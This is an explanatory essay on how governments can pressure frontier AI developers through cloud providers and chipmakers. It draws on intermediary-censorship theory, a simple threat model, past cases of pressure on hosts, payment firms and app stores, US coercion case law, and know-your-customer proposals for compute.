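# Cloud providers and chipmakers as pressure points on AI developers

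## How a government can reach a company through its suppliers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, need vast amounts of processing capacity, or compute, to train those models and run them for users. Google runs its own data centers, but most other developers rent compute from cloud providers, which in turn depend on a few chipmakers. A developer can therefore be very valuable but own little of the hardware it uses. Fortune (2026) reported in June that investors had most recently valued Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, at $965 billion. Anthropic rents its compute from Amazon, Google and others.

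AI developers' dependence on cloud providers and chipmakers gives governments two ways to put pressure on them. In direct regulation, a legislature writes a rule for developers, an agency enforces it, and a developer that objects can go to court. In indirect pressure, officials order, threaten or ask an intermediary to act. An intermediary is a firm that stands between the government and its real target and can supply, carry or refuse that target. Governments have used indirect pressure on app stores, which can remove an app whose maker is out of the government's reach. With AI, the method is much the same whether the purpose is safety, such as stopping a developer from running a dangerous model, or politics, such as punishing a developer that has refused the government something.

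Lawyers developed most of the theory in writing about the early internet. Kreimer (2006), in *Censorship by Proxy*, observed that a censor traditionally dealt with a speaker and a listener, but online a chain of firms connects the two, and the censor can target the weakest. He saw that this let the state govern conduct otherwise beyond its authority, while the intermediary paid for most of the monitoring and enforcement. He thought it dangerous, because private firms make mistakes, give the target no hearing and care mainly about their own exposure. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, was more favorable, arguing that intermediaries had let American regulators curb the worst online harms with fairly little intervention and without redesigning the network.

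### The chain from chip to customer

The AI supply chain begins with a chip designer such as Nvidia, which sends its designs to a manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan and gets back finished chips. Other firms build the chips into servers and install the servers in data centers, where they need electricity, cooling and network lines. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes the capacity a developer has under contract from the capacity that has power and permits, and only the second can run a model.

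The cloud provider then rents the machines out. *Platform power in AI* (Luitse, 2024) describes three layers of cloud service. In the bottom layer, customers rent processors, storage and networking. The middle layer adds tools for building and training models. The top layer offers finished services, such as language generation, that customers use over the network without managing the hardware. A frontier developer needs the bottom layer most, and its own models may be sold in the top one. The developer then sells access to its models to businesses and the public, either directly or through a cloud provider's catalog.

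How fast a supplier can act depends on what it sells. A cloud provider sells continuing access, which it can suspend. A chipmaker that has delivered its chips can generally withhold only the next shipment, and the developer can keep using the chips it has. Developers also pay their suppliers on uneven terms. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) uses the company's filing for a public share sale to show that Anthropic has promised its suppliers billions, while its own customers may leave at any time.

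Real supply chains are more complicated than this, and Amazon and Google each occupy several links. InterCapital, an investment firm, describes Anthropic as running on Amazon's Trainium chips in Amazon's cloud, and on Google's chips, which Broadcom designs and supplies. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* adds SpaceX, whose prospectus records an agreement for capacity in two clusters of data centers.

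EFF, an American digital-rights group, points out that a censor who meets resistance from one provider can try that provider's own supplier. For AI, this would mean going from the cloud provider to the chipmaker. Pressure on the chipmaker is less targeted, because a cloud provider can close one developer's account, while a chipmaker that cuts off a cloud provider hurts all of that provider's customers. Officials also have few large cloud providers to approach. Luitse cites a 2024 industry estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 68% of the world cloud market.

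### A supplier's four roles

Amazon supplies Anthropic with compute, sells Claude models to businesses through its Bedrock service, owns Anthropic shares and develops its own AI. Google is in the same position. Smart Investor Research's *The $850 Billion Question* (2026) notes how odd it is that Google, a major backer of Anthropic, distributes Claude while its own Gemini models compete with it. These roles give a supplier conflicting interests when an official asks it to put pressure on Anthropic.

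A supplier that provides a developer's compute can stop the developer's training runs and its service to users. If the supplier also sells the developer's models, it can take the milder step of removing them from its catalog while continuing to provide compute. The developer then loses sales but stays in business. A government that wants to hurt a developer without destroying it might well prefer this step, and a supplier might find it easier to agree to.

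A supplier that owns shares in a developer has a reason to resist cutting it off, since doing so would damage the supplier's own investment, but those shares do not necessarily carry votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners". A trust can elect most of the board, and a founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. A supplier that wanted Anthropic to give way to a government would therefore have to use its contracts and persuasion rather than votes.

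A supplier that competes with the developer has a commercial reason to act against it, because some of the customers the developer loses will switch to the supplier's own models. An official's demand may give the supplier cover to do so. A shareholding in the developer gives the supplier a reason to resist. Which incentive is stronger depends on the size of the shareholding and how closely the products compete, and outsiders can usually only guess at both.

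### Orders, threats, conditions and requests

A government can pressure a supplier in four ways, of which a legal order is the most visible. Kreimer recounts that Congress acted against online gambling in 2006 by letting federal regulators require payment systems to block gambling transactions and letting officials seek court orders against internet intermediaries. Anyone can read such an order, and the firm that receives it can challenge it.

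A government can threaten punishment without issuing a written order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable. It asked for their cooperation, reminded them that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions, and sent the lists to the police, who followed up. The Supreme Court struck this down as informal censorship, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024).

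Officials can also attach a condition to a benefit, such as a government contract, a license or leniency. If the firm already relies on the benefit, the condition is hard to distinguish from a threat. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's insurance and banking regulator, had offered to let an insurer avoid liability for unrelated infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that such conduct, if proved, would violate the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. It did not need to decide whether the offer was a threat or an inducement, because either could be coercive.

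An informal request carries no stated penalty. Kreimer's example is an FBI "good corporate citizenship program", under which agents asked internet companies to take down constitutionally protected material that the bureau disliked. One target was a video about an imaginary attack on Times Square on New Year's Eve, and the hosting company readily complied.

Whether an official's request counts as persuasion or coercion depends on context. American courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. In *Vullo* the Court gave particular weight to regulatory power, reasoning that the greater and more direct an official's authority, the less free a firm feels to ignore a suggestion. The ruling concerns the suppression of speech, so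 it may not cover demands made to AI suppliers about safety testing or military use.

*Orwell's Armchair* (Bambauer, 2012) sorts the methods of internet censorship into direct control, deputizing intermediaries, payment, pretext and persuasion. Pretext, the use of a power meant for one purpose to achieve another, is relevant here because a threat to a large supplier often has to rest on an unrelated power. Bambauer concluded that open, formal censorship is preferable to the indirect kind. He argued that American law significantly restrains only the deputizing of intermediaries and leaves officials considerable freedom to use the other methods.

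### Kraakman's gatekeepers

Whether a state *should* work through third parties is an older question. The standard treatment is by Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, who was thinking mostly of accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A gatekeeper, in his sense, is a private party that can disrupt misconduct by withholding its cooperation from the wrongdoer, and gatekeeper liability is the penalty for failing to withhold it. As Zittrain quotes him, Kraakman set four conditions:

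- There is serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter.
- Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or inadequate.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

He also counted the cost to innocent third parties, whose dealings with the gatekeeper become more difficult.

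The first condition is the hardest to meet when the target is a frontier developer. The theory applies best to wrongdoers who are hard to find or can't pay a fine. A large AI company is easy to find and has assets, so its home government can fine it directly. If that government goes to the supplier instead, it probably has no law against what the developer is doing, or the law is too slow. Kraakman's argument does not cover cases where there is no such law, because it assumes misconduct. A foreign government has a better case for going to the supplier when the developer has no office on its territory but the cloud provider has a data center there.

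Suppliers earn money from developers, so the second condition is probably easy to satisfy. The third depends on whether the developer has substitutes. Morningstar notes that Anthropic has deliberately spread its compute across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, so no single supplier can reliably stop it. Several suppliers acting together could, and so could a single supplier if the others had no spare capacity.

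Whether the fourth condition is met depends on what the supplier is asked to do. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report misconduct, from bouncers, who turn away customers on simple grounds, and chaperones, who know a client well enough to monitor and influence its conduct. A cloud provider can easily act as a bouncer by turning away a customer the government has named. Judging whether a customer's new model is safe is a chaperone's work, and a company that rents out machines has no obvious expertise in it.

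States have made this arrangement permanent in banking. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that states choose gatekeepers to deter misconduct cheaply, since firms at the front line can often detect it earlier and at lower cost than the police. He cites HSBC, which paid an $85 million fine for poor monitoring of money laundering and then had to improve its checks and report suspicious transactions. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that gatekeeper liability only supplements the liability of wrongdoers, and that its defenders must show the combination to be more cost-effective than the alternatives, which they can rarely do. Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers*, worries that a badly designed scheme gives the enforcing firm unaccountable authority over its business partners.

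### A simple model of the threat

Suppose a government tells a cloud provider to drop a developer or face punishment. Let *p* be the chance, as the provider sees it, that punishment will follow if it refuses, and *P* the size of that punishment. Let *V* be the value of the developer as a customer, and *C* the legal and reputational cost of dropping it: a lawsuit for breach of contract, say, and nervousness among other customers. A provider that cares only about expected money drops the developer when

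*pP* > *V* + *C*.

Suppose *P* is $40 billion, *V* is $10 billion and *C* is $1 billion. Dropping the developer would cost the provider $11 billion, or 27.5% of *P*, so the provider gives in if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 27.5%. These values are invented, and different ones would change the threshold a lot.

| Case | *P* | *V* | *C* | Provider drops the customer if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
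| Base case | $40 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | 27.5% |
| Provider would also lose $5 billion on its shares in the developer | $40 billion | $15 billion | $1 billion | 40% |
| Milder punishment | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | No chance is high enough |
| Web host with one small customer | $1 million | $1,000 | Nil | 0.1% |

The last row reflects Kreimer's point about the internet that one more customer is worth so little to a host that almost any penalty outweighs it, and even official displeasure may be enough. He added that a cautious firm will drop a risky customer even when the expected penalty only equals what the customer brings in, to avoid the risk. A frontier developer is a much more valuable customer, so a government needs a larger or more believable threat. The form of the pressure matters here mostly because it changes *p*. A legal order with a fixed penalty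 raises *p* toward 1, while a polite request leaves it low, though seldom at zero if the person asking also regulates the firm.

The developer can concede before the provider decides whether to drop it. Let *q* be the developer's estimate of the chance that the provider will drop it, *L* the loss it would then suffer, and *K* the cost of conceding what the government wants. The developer concedes when *qL* > *K*. If *L* is $50 billion and *K* is $5 billion, it concedes when *q* is above 10%.

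Suppose the provider privately puts the chance of punishment at 20%. That is below its threshold of 27.5%, so it would keep the developer. But the developer doesn't know this, and it puts the chance of being dropped at one in five. Its expected loss is $10 billion, twice the cost of the concession, so it concedes. The threat has worked even though the government punished no one and the provider would have kept the developer. Kreimer described the same effect among online speakers, who censor themselves to keep their access once an upstream company adopts a restrictive policy. The absence of cut-offs is therefore poor evidence that there was no pressure, but it isn't evidence of pressure either, because developers also change course for their own reasons.

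A developer may be more willing to resist if it has an alternative supplier or expects further demands. Kreimer's speakers give in only if doing so is less burdensome than finding a more permissive intermediary, and a developer that can move its work elsewhere within weeks has a much smaller *L*. If conceding once invites the government to come back, *K* also includes the later concessions, so a developer may refuse a first request that looks minor on its own.

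## Web hosts, payment firms and app stores under government pressure, 2010–2025

Kreimer wrote before Apple opened its App Store and when Amazon was just starting to rent out servers. In the two decades since, governments have pressured "weakest links" much larger than the small web hosts he had in mind. The best-known cases concern speech, and in most of them the supplier gave in within days.

### WikiLeaks and its suppliers, 2010

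WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing about 250,000 American diplomatic cables on November 28, 2010. Attackers were flooding its servers with traffic, so it had rented space from Amazon, whose cloud could handle the load. Two days later, staff of Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted Amazon to ask about the arrangement. Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks the next day. Lieberman announced the decision and urged other companies to follow.

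Lieberman had no power to order any of this. Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted its decision and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service, which required customers to own the rights to their content and not to use it to cause injury. That may be true, but a company that had given in to a senator could have said the same. Tableau Software, a small firm that hosted charts about the cables, said openly that it had removed them because of Lieberman's public request.

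PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks on about December 3, 2010, and MasterCard and Visa did the same over the next four days. PayPal cited a letter in which the State Department's legal adviser had called WikiLeaks' possession of the leaked diplomatic cables illegal. The letter was addressed to WikiLeaks, not to PayPal, and no court had convicted WikiLeaks of anything. In January 2011 the Treasury turned down a congressman's request to put WikiLeaks on its sanctions list, saying it lacked the evidence, but the payment firms had already voluntarily done much of what sanctions would have required.

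WikiLeaks stayed online by moving to hosts in Europe, and supporters put up more than a thousand copies of the site within days. When a French minister, Éric Besson, tried to get it off French servers, the hosting company OVH asked the courts whether hosting it was legal. The judges did not order its removal, and OVH continued to host it. Payment services were much harder to replace, because the world has thousands of web hosts but only a few card networks. WikiLeaks said in October 2011 that the payment blockade had destroyed 95% of its revenue, and it temporarily stopped publishing to raise money. It won a victory in 2013, when Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner, Valitor, to reopen a donation channel. But the ruling came more than two years after the cut-off, and it rested on breach of contract rather than free speech.

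### A police map and a voting app, 2019–2021

HKmap.live let people in Hong Kong mark police positions on a shared map during the 2019 protests. Apple rejected the app, then approved it in early October. On October 8 the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, accused Apple of helping rioters, and Apple removed the app the next day. Tim Cook, the chief executive, told staff that Hong Kong's cybercrime police and local users had supplied credible information that people were using the map to attack officers and commit crimes where no police were present. The app's developers said they knew of no such case.

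No Chinese official publicly threatened Apple with a particular penalty. But Apple assembled most of its iPhones in China and sold many there, while the free map app earned it nothing. In the previous section's model, *P* was enormous and *V* was close to zero, so even a small chance of punishment would have been enough reason to remove the app.

In 2021, allies of Alexei Navalny, the jailed Russian opposition leader, ran an app that told voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. A court had banned Navalny's organizations as extremist in June, and in August the communications regulator demanded that Apple and Google remove the app. Both companies kept it up for about four weeks, risking fines that were small for firms of their size. Bailiffs visited Google's Moscow office on September 14. Both companies removed the app on September 17, the first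 of three days of voting.

The *New York Times* reported at the time that the authorities had threatened to prosecute named Google employees in Russia. In March 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that agents had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow with an ultimatum to remove the app within 24 hours or go to prison. A company can treat a fine as a business cost, but few companies will let an employee go to prison over an app. The timing made the removal worse for Navalny's team, who had no time left to move their users elsewhere. The team published its lists of candidates in videos and shared documents, and Google blocked some of those too.

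Russia had failed with similar methods three years earlier. In April 2018 the regulator tried to block Telegram, a messaging service that had refused to hand over encryption keys, and asked Apple and Google to remove the app. When Telegram moved its traffic to rented cloud servers, the regulator blocked millions of internet addresses belonging to Amazon and Google, which knocked out unrelated Russian businesses. Apple and Google kept Telegram in their stores, though according to its founder, Pavel Durov, Apple held up its updates for several weeks and released them in June after he complained publicly. Telegram kept working for most users, and Russia lifted the ban in 2020.

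### The TikTok law, 2025

The American law against TikTok was indirect pressure in its most formal shape. Congress passed it in April 2024 because it feared that China could use the video app, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, for spying or propaganda. The law gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025 to sell. After that date, no app store could distribute or update TikTok in the United States and no hosting company could serve it. The penalty for the intermediary was up to $5,000 for each American user who got access to the app as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was

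170 million × $5,000 = $850 billion.

The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on January 17. TikTok stopped working for its American users late the next day, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. Donald Trump, then president-elect, promised that companies would face no liability for keeping the app running. Oracle and other hosts relied on his promise and restored service within about half a day. On January 20 he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days.

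Apple and Google nevertheless kept TikTok out of their stores until February 13. A president's order cannot repeal a statute, and a later administration might have sued over violations committed during the pause. If carrying TikTok were worth $1 billion to a store, an invented figure, then with a penalty of $850 billion the store should drop the app if it put the chance of punishment above about 0.12%. A promise on social media doesn't bring the risk that low. The stores restored the app after the Justice Department wrote to the companies that they had incurred no liability and that it was giving up any claims against them. The letters became public in July 2025.

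Trump extended the pause repeatedly, and in January 2026 ByteDance handed control of the American business to a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%. The law thus changed TikTok's ownership about a year late, and no one paid a fine. For most of 2025, Apple, Google and Oracle openly did what the statute prohibited and relied on assurances from the officials who could have punished them.

### Microsoft and two sets of sanctions, 2025

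In February 2025 Trump authorized sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. His administration then sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies may not provide services to a sanctioned person, and violations can be crimes. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

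Microsoft described a narrower action than the later headlines did. The company said that it had at no point stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. If so, the court knew of the disconnection in advance. Microsoft's statement leaves open whether the company or the court took the final step, though Khan lost his account either way. The court was evidently not reassured, and by October 2025 it was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

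The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on July 18, 2025. Four days later, Nayara's staff lost access to their Microsoft email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension and that it had paid for its licenses in full. Microsoft restored the services within days of the filing, before the court had ruled. Microsoft said it was discussing continuity of service with the European Union.

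The interruption lasted about eight days. Nayara could afford to sue, its home courts had authority over Microsoft's Indian business, and it was a large customer in a country where Microsoft wanted to grow. Few of the other targets had all three advantages. The case also shows that a supplier operating on several continents may follow the strictest law that applies to any part of it, at least until someone challenges it.

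### ICEBlock, 2025

ICEBlock let iPhone users report sightings of officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American deportation agency, and alerted other users within about five miles. Apple approved it in April 2025 after its developer, Joshua Aaron, addressed some privacy concerns. CNN profiled him that summer. In a letter to Apple, Raskin (2026), the leading Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, recounted that administration officials responded by accusing CNN of inciting violence against officers, and that Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, called the app an obstruction of justice. The publicity helped the app collect hundreds of thousands of downloads, according to WBHM's *Legal experts condemn Apple bowing to White House’s request*.

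On September 24, 2025, a gunman fired on an ICE office in Dallas, killing two detainees and then himself. On October 2 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, announced that her office had contacted Apple that day, "demanding that they remove ICEBlock". Apple took the app down within hours (Fortune, 2025). The company said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks, and it also removed similar apps. Google removed comparable apps the same day but said the Justice Department had not approached it. *Apple removes ICE tracking apps after pressure by Trump administration* (Reuters, 2025) described the episode as a rare case of apps being removed at the federal government's demand.

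Officials disagree about how dangerous the app was. Republicans on the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote that the Dallas gunman had used ICEBlock to track agents before the shooting. Other officials said only that he had searched for apps of this kind. Raskin answered that no evidence connected ICEBlock to the attack and that nobody needs an app to find a stationary government building. He seems right about Dallas, but the broader worry that a live map could help someone ambush officers on the street doesn't depend on what the gunman did.

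Apple gave a fuller explanation in a July 2026 letter to Raskin, which CNN obtained. Sellers (2026), in *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety*, reported that the company attributed the removal to safety concerns, including those the administration had raised. Drawing on the same CNN story, Alvarado (2026), in *Apple Faces Scrutiny for Removing Apps Alerting Users to ICE Operations*, adds that Apple said it had then made its own evaluation and concluded that the apps could reveal the locations of officers and of people near them, such as protesters and detainees. Raskin replied that navigation apps in Apple's own store let drivers report police in real time, and he asked for an independent review.

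Apple was then relying on assurances about TikTok from the same Justice Department. Nobody has shown that this influenced its decision, but a company with a potential liability that large has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with the officials who have agreed to overlook it.

### What removal from an app store does

When a store removes an app, it stops new downloads. Copies already on people's phones usually keep working, because the store doesn't control the developer's servers. But Tsai (2025) notes in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, a software developer's blog post, that existing users get no updates and can't transfer the app to a new phone. The app then declines as users replace their phones, new versions of the operating system break old code, and security flaws go unrepaired.

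The effect of removal from an app store depends on whether the developer has other ways to reach users. HKmap.live also ran as a website that people could add to an iPhone's home screen. ICEBlock had neither a website nor an Android version, so Tsai expected its removal to end the app eventually. Android phones let users install software from outside Google's store, while Apple mostly forbids this outside the European Union. Almost four weeks out of the stores did TikTok little harm, because its American users already had the app and its hosting companies had resumed service.

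Losing a host cuts off all of a service's users at once, whereas removal from an app store first blocks new ones. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and Parler was offline for about a month. No government had ordered Amazon to do this. A frontier AI developer that lost its compute would be in a position closer to Parler's than to ICEBlock's.

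### Why suppliers give way, and what officials may fairly ask

Kreimer's explanation, that one customer is worth less to a supplier than official goodwill, fits most of these cases. ICEBlock and HKmap.live were free apps, and WikiLeaks was a trivial account for Amazon. He also doubted that competition would solve the problem, because a supplier that defends an unpopular customer bears the whole burden of doing so, while most of the benefit goes to readers and speakers who pay it nothing.

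His argument also concerned mistakes. A 2002 Pennsylvania law let the state's attorney general make internet providers block child pornography, and the office mostly used informal notices instead of court orders. The providers' cheapest method was to block whole internet addresses, which many sites may share. In 2004 a federal judge struck the law down after finding that providers had blocked more than a million innocent sites in order to block fewer than 400 illegal ones. Apple's removal of "similar apps" along with ICEBlock partly resembles this overblocking. One of the apps it removed that autumn, Eyes Up, stores videos of past ICE operations and, according to its creator, Mark Hodges, gives no live locations.

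Kreimer wanted judges to revive the doctrines they had developed against the blacklists of the 1950s, when officials named suspected communists and left private employers to fire them. He thought courts should hold the government responsible for what it gets a private company to do.

Defenders of official contact with companies answer that governments know things that companies don't and would often want to know. Police may learn that someone is using an app to plan attacks, and an intelligence agency may spot a foreign propaganda network before the platform does. Officials also have a right to argue for their opinions. When the Supreme Court heard *Murthy v. Missouri* in 2024, Justices Kavanaugh and Kagan, who had both worked in the White House, pointed out that officials routinely call reporters and press them to drop or change a story. If all such calls were unconstitutional, governing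 would be very difficult.

That reply justifies telling Apple about a risk and letting Apple decide. It gives less support to what Bondi described, a demand from the head of a department that can prosecute, followed by a public announcement that the company had complied. An official who believes an app is illegal can also ask a judge for an order, and the developer then gets to answer. But courts are slow, and a warning about imminent violence may not be able to wait for a ruling.

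### How American courts separate persuasion from coercion

The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies. Apple may refuse an app for almost any reason, so a developer whose app is removed has a free-speech claim only against government officials. The developer has to prove both that the officials coerced Apple and that Apple removed the app because of that coercion.

The law on coercion starts with *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of objectionable books. The commission had no power to punish anyone, and the state argued that it had merely given advice, which distributors were free to ignore. The Supreme Court looked at how distributors had responded in practice. One testified that he had stopped selling the listed titles and returned his stock to avoid trouble, and police officers had visited him to see what he was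 doing about them. The Court observed that people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats of prosecution. It also let the publishers sue even though the commission had written only to distributors, a holding that a target like Aaron needs to get into court.

*Backpage v. Dart* (2015) is the closest precedent for pressure on suppliers of infrastructure. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted the classified-advertising site Backpage to stop carrying ads for sex. He had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. In 2015 he wrote to Visa and MasterCard on his official letterhead, asking them to "cease and desist" from letting people use their cards to pay for such ads. He mentioned the federal law against money laundering and asked each company to name a contact for his office. Both companies dropped Backpage within about two days.

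The federal appeals court in Chicago ordered Dart to stop. Judge Richard Posner wrote that an official may criticize a company freely but may not use the threat of government power to close off an avenue of expression. This held even though the sheriff had no authority over card companies and probably could not have carried out his threat. A Visa executive stated that the company had not felt threatened, but Posner gave this little weight because a company is unlikely to admit that it yielded to a threat. He relied instead on the fact that two competing card companies that had processed Backpage's payments for years both left within days of the same letter.

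In 2023 the federal appeals court in San Francisco found no coercion in two milder cases. In the first, a California election office had used Twitter's reporting channel to flag posts it considered false. Twitter usually agreed with the office, but nothing suggested that it would suffer for refusing, so the court treated the flags as requests. In the second, Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Amazon to complain about a book on COVID-19. The judges noted that a single senator has no power to penalize Amazon by herself. By that reasoning WikiLeaks would have had a weak claim over Lieberman's inquiry, although a committee chairman has somewhat more influence than an ordinary member.

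In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials violate the First Amendment if their conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of official punishment made in order to punish or suppress speech. The NRA's allegations easily met this test. Vullo regulated the insurers directly and had open investigations into them when, according to the NRA, she offered leniency to executives at the insurance market Lloyd's. Three insurance businesses then signed agreements with her department, paid fines in the millions of dollars and gave up NRA programs. The NRA still got no money from Vullo, because a federal appeals court in New York held in July 2025 that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 for her to be personally liable.

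### Why causation is so hard to prove

A month after *Vullo*, the Court ruled against the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* without deciding whether government officials had coerced social-media platforms. Two states and five social-media users had sued Biden administration officials, who had pressed Facebook, Twitter and others, sometimes angrily, to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. In 2023, a judge in Louisiana had issued a sweeping order limiting contacts between much of the federal government and the platforms.

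The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the stake in a dispute that a person needs in order to sue. Each plaintiff had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic, and that the platform had restricted that plaintiff's posts as a result. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so before most of the contacts from officials. The health activist Jill Hines came closest to showing the link, but Facebook had started restricting her before much of the pressure she complained of. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order covering future conduct, they also had to show that the pressure was likely to continue, but by 2024 it had largely faded.

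Justice Alito, dissenting in Murthy v. Missouri, thought the record showed plain coercion. He warned that officials would learn from that ruling and NRA v. Vullo that a blunt threat like Vullo's loses in court but a more sophisticated campaign may not. He has a point, because Murthy gives officials a reason to spread their pressure over many months and conversations, and to target companies that already have a relevant policy.

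Nearly every supplier has terms of service broad enough to justify a removal and will cite them whether or not an official called, which makes it harder to prove that government pressure caused the removal. The supplier also holds the emails and meeting notes that would settle the question, but it is rarely a party to the case. Even if the target wins completely against the officials, the supplier can still keep it out, because a court can order the government to stop threatening Apple but can't use the First Amendment to make Apple carry an app.

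A target therefore does best when the supplier acted suddenly, had previously approved the same content, and gave in to an official who boasted about it. The ICE app removals had all three features.

### The ICE lawsuits, 2025–2026

Aaron sued Bondi, Noem and other officials in Washington, D.C., on December 8, 2025. He claims that the government coerced Apple and threatened to prosecute him, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*. He says that after four officials publicly warned that he was under investigation, he gave up plans for an Android version, changed his travel and switched to encrypted communications.

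In its motion to dismiss, which follows *Murthy* closely, the government argues that Aaron merely assumes official criticism led to the removal and hasn't separated it from Apple's independent reasons for moderating its store. The government also argues that nobody said anything to Apple that a reasonable person would take as a threat. Aaron answers that Bondi herself described a demand and Apple's compliance with it. Apple's July 2026 letter offers some support to both sides. The company names the administration's concerns as part of what prompted it, and then describes its own evaluation.

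A parallel case in Illinois moved faster. Kassandra Rosado, who ran a Facebook group for ICE sightings around Chicago, and Hodges's company sued Bondi and Noem in February 2026, after Facebook disabled the group and Apple removed Eyes Up under a guideline against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content". On April 17 Judge Jorge Alonso ruled that the plaintiffs were likely to win, finding that the officials had "demanded, rather than requested" the removals (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026).

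Judge Alonso found a threat in statements by Bondi and Noem, according to extracts from his opinion on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Bondi had taken credit for the removal of ICEBlock and said that the government would not stop at arresting violent criminals. Noem had told platforms to be proactive against people who published agents' identities, and promised in the same post to prosecute those people. Alonso conceded that these statements might not be direct threats against Facebook or Apple, but held that they were "intimations of a threat", which was enough under *Bantam Books*. The technology blog Techdirt identified causation as the element present in this case but missing from *Murthy*.

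Alonso modeled his order of May 5 on the one against Sheriff Dart, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*, and on August 4 he refused to dismiss the case. On November 12 the government agreed to make the order permanent, as the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) announced in *VICTORY*. Officials must stop pressing the companies to suppress the group and the app, and must notify Apple and Meta, Facebook's owner, of the ruling. The order protects only those two plaintiffs and doesn't require Apple to restore Eyes Up to its store. The app was still available from its own website and Google's store, according to the Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026).

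The administration had initially promised the opposite policy. Calvert (2026), a First Amendment scholar, points out that Trump signed an order on his first day back in office condemning the Biden administration for this kind of pressure on platforms.

As of November 16, 2026, more than thirteen months after Apple removed ICEBlock, the docket showed no decision on the motion to dismiss Aaron's case. His lawyers had filed notices of new legal authority in April and twice in August, but the Illinois ruling does not bind a judge in Washington.

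## Proposals to make cloud providers enforce AI rules, 2023–2025

The officials who pressed Amazon, Visa and Apple mostly improvised, by phone or letter. In 2023, AI policy researchers began to propose a standing legal arrangement instead. To protect public safety and national security, the law would require cloud providers to know who was training the most powerful models, keep records, and cut off developers that broke the rules.

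The idea grew partly out of a gap in export controls, which are legal limits on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or nationals. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese organizations could still rent the same chips over the internet. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, says this use became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

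### A know-your-customer scheme for compute

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed applying know-your-customer rules, which are used in banking, to compute providers. Such rules require a supplier to identify its customers, keep records and report certain customers. Microsoft had already called for something similar in AI.

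The scheme would apply only to customers whose total purchase of arithmetic operations exceeded a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the strongest models. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, so the rule would have covered a handful of customers, all of whom could afford the paperwork. The government would revise the threshold regularly, because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute.

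A customer above the threshold would give the provider its incorporation papers, the names of its directors, and a general description of what it wanted the compute for. It would also identify its beneficial owners, with their home addresses and identification numbers. A beneficial owner is anyone who substantially controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would check all this against official registries, watch for changes in use, and tell the government about any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile written by officials. Egan and Heim's suggested warning signs included a sanctions listing, an unclear source of funds, and a request for far more compute than the leading models needed.

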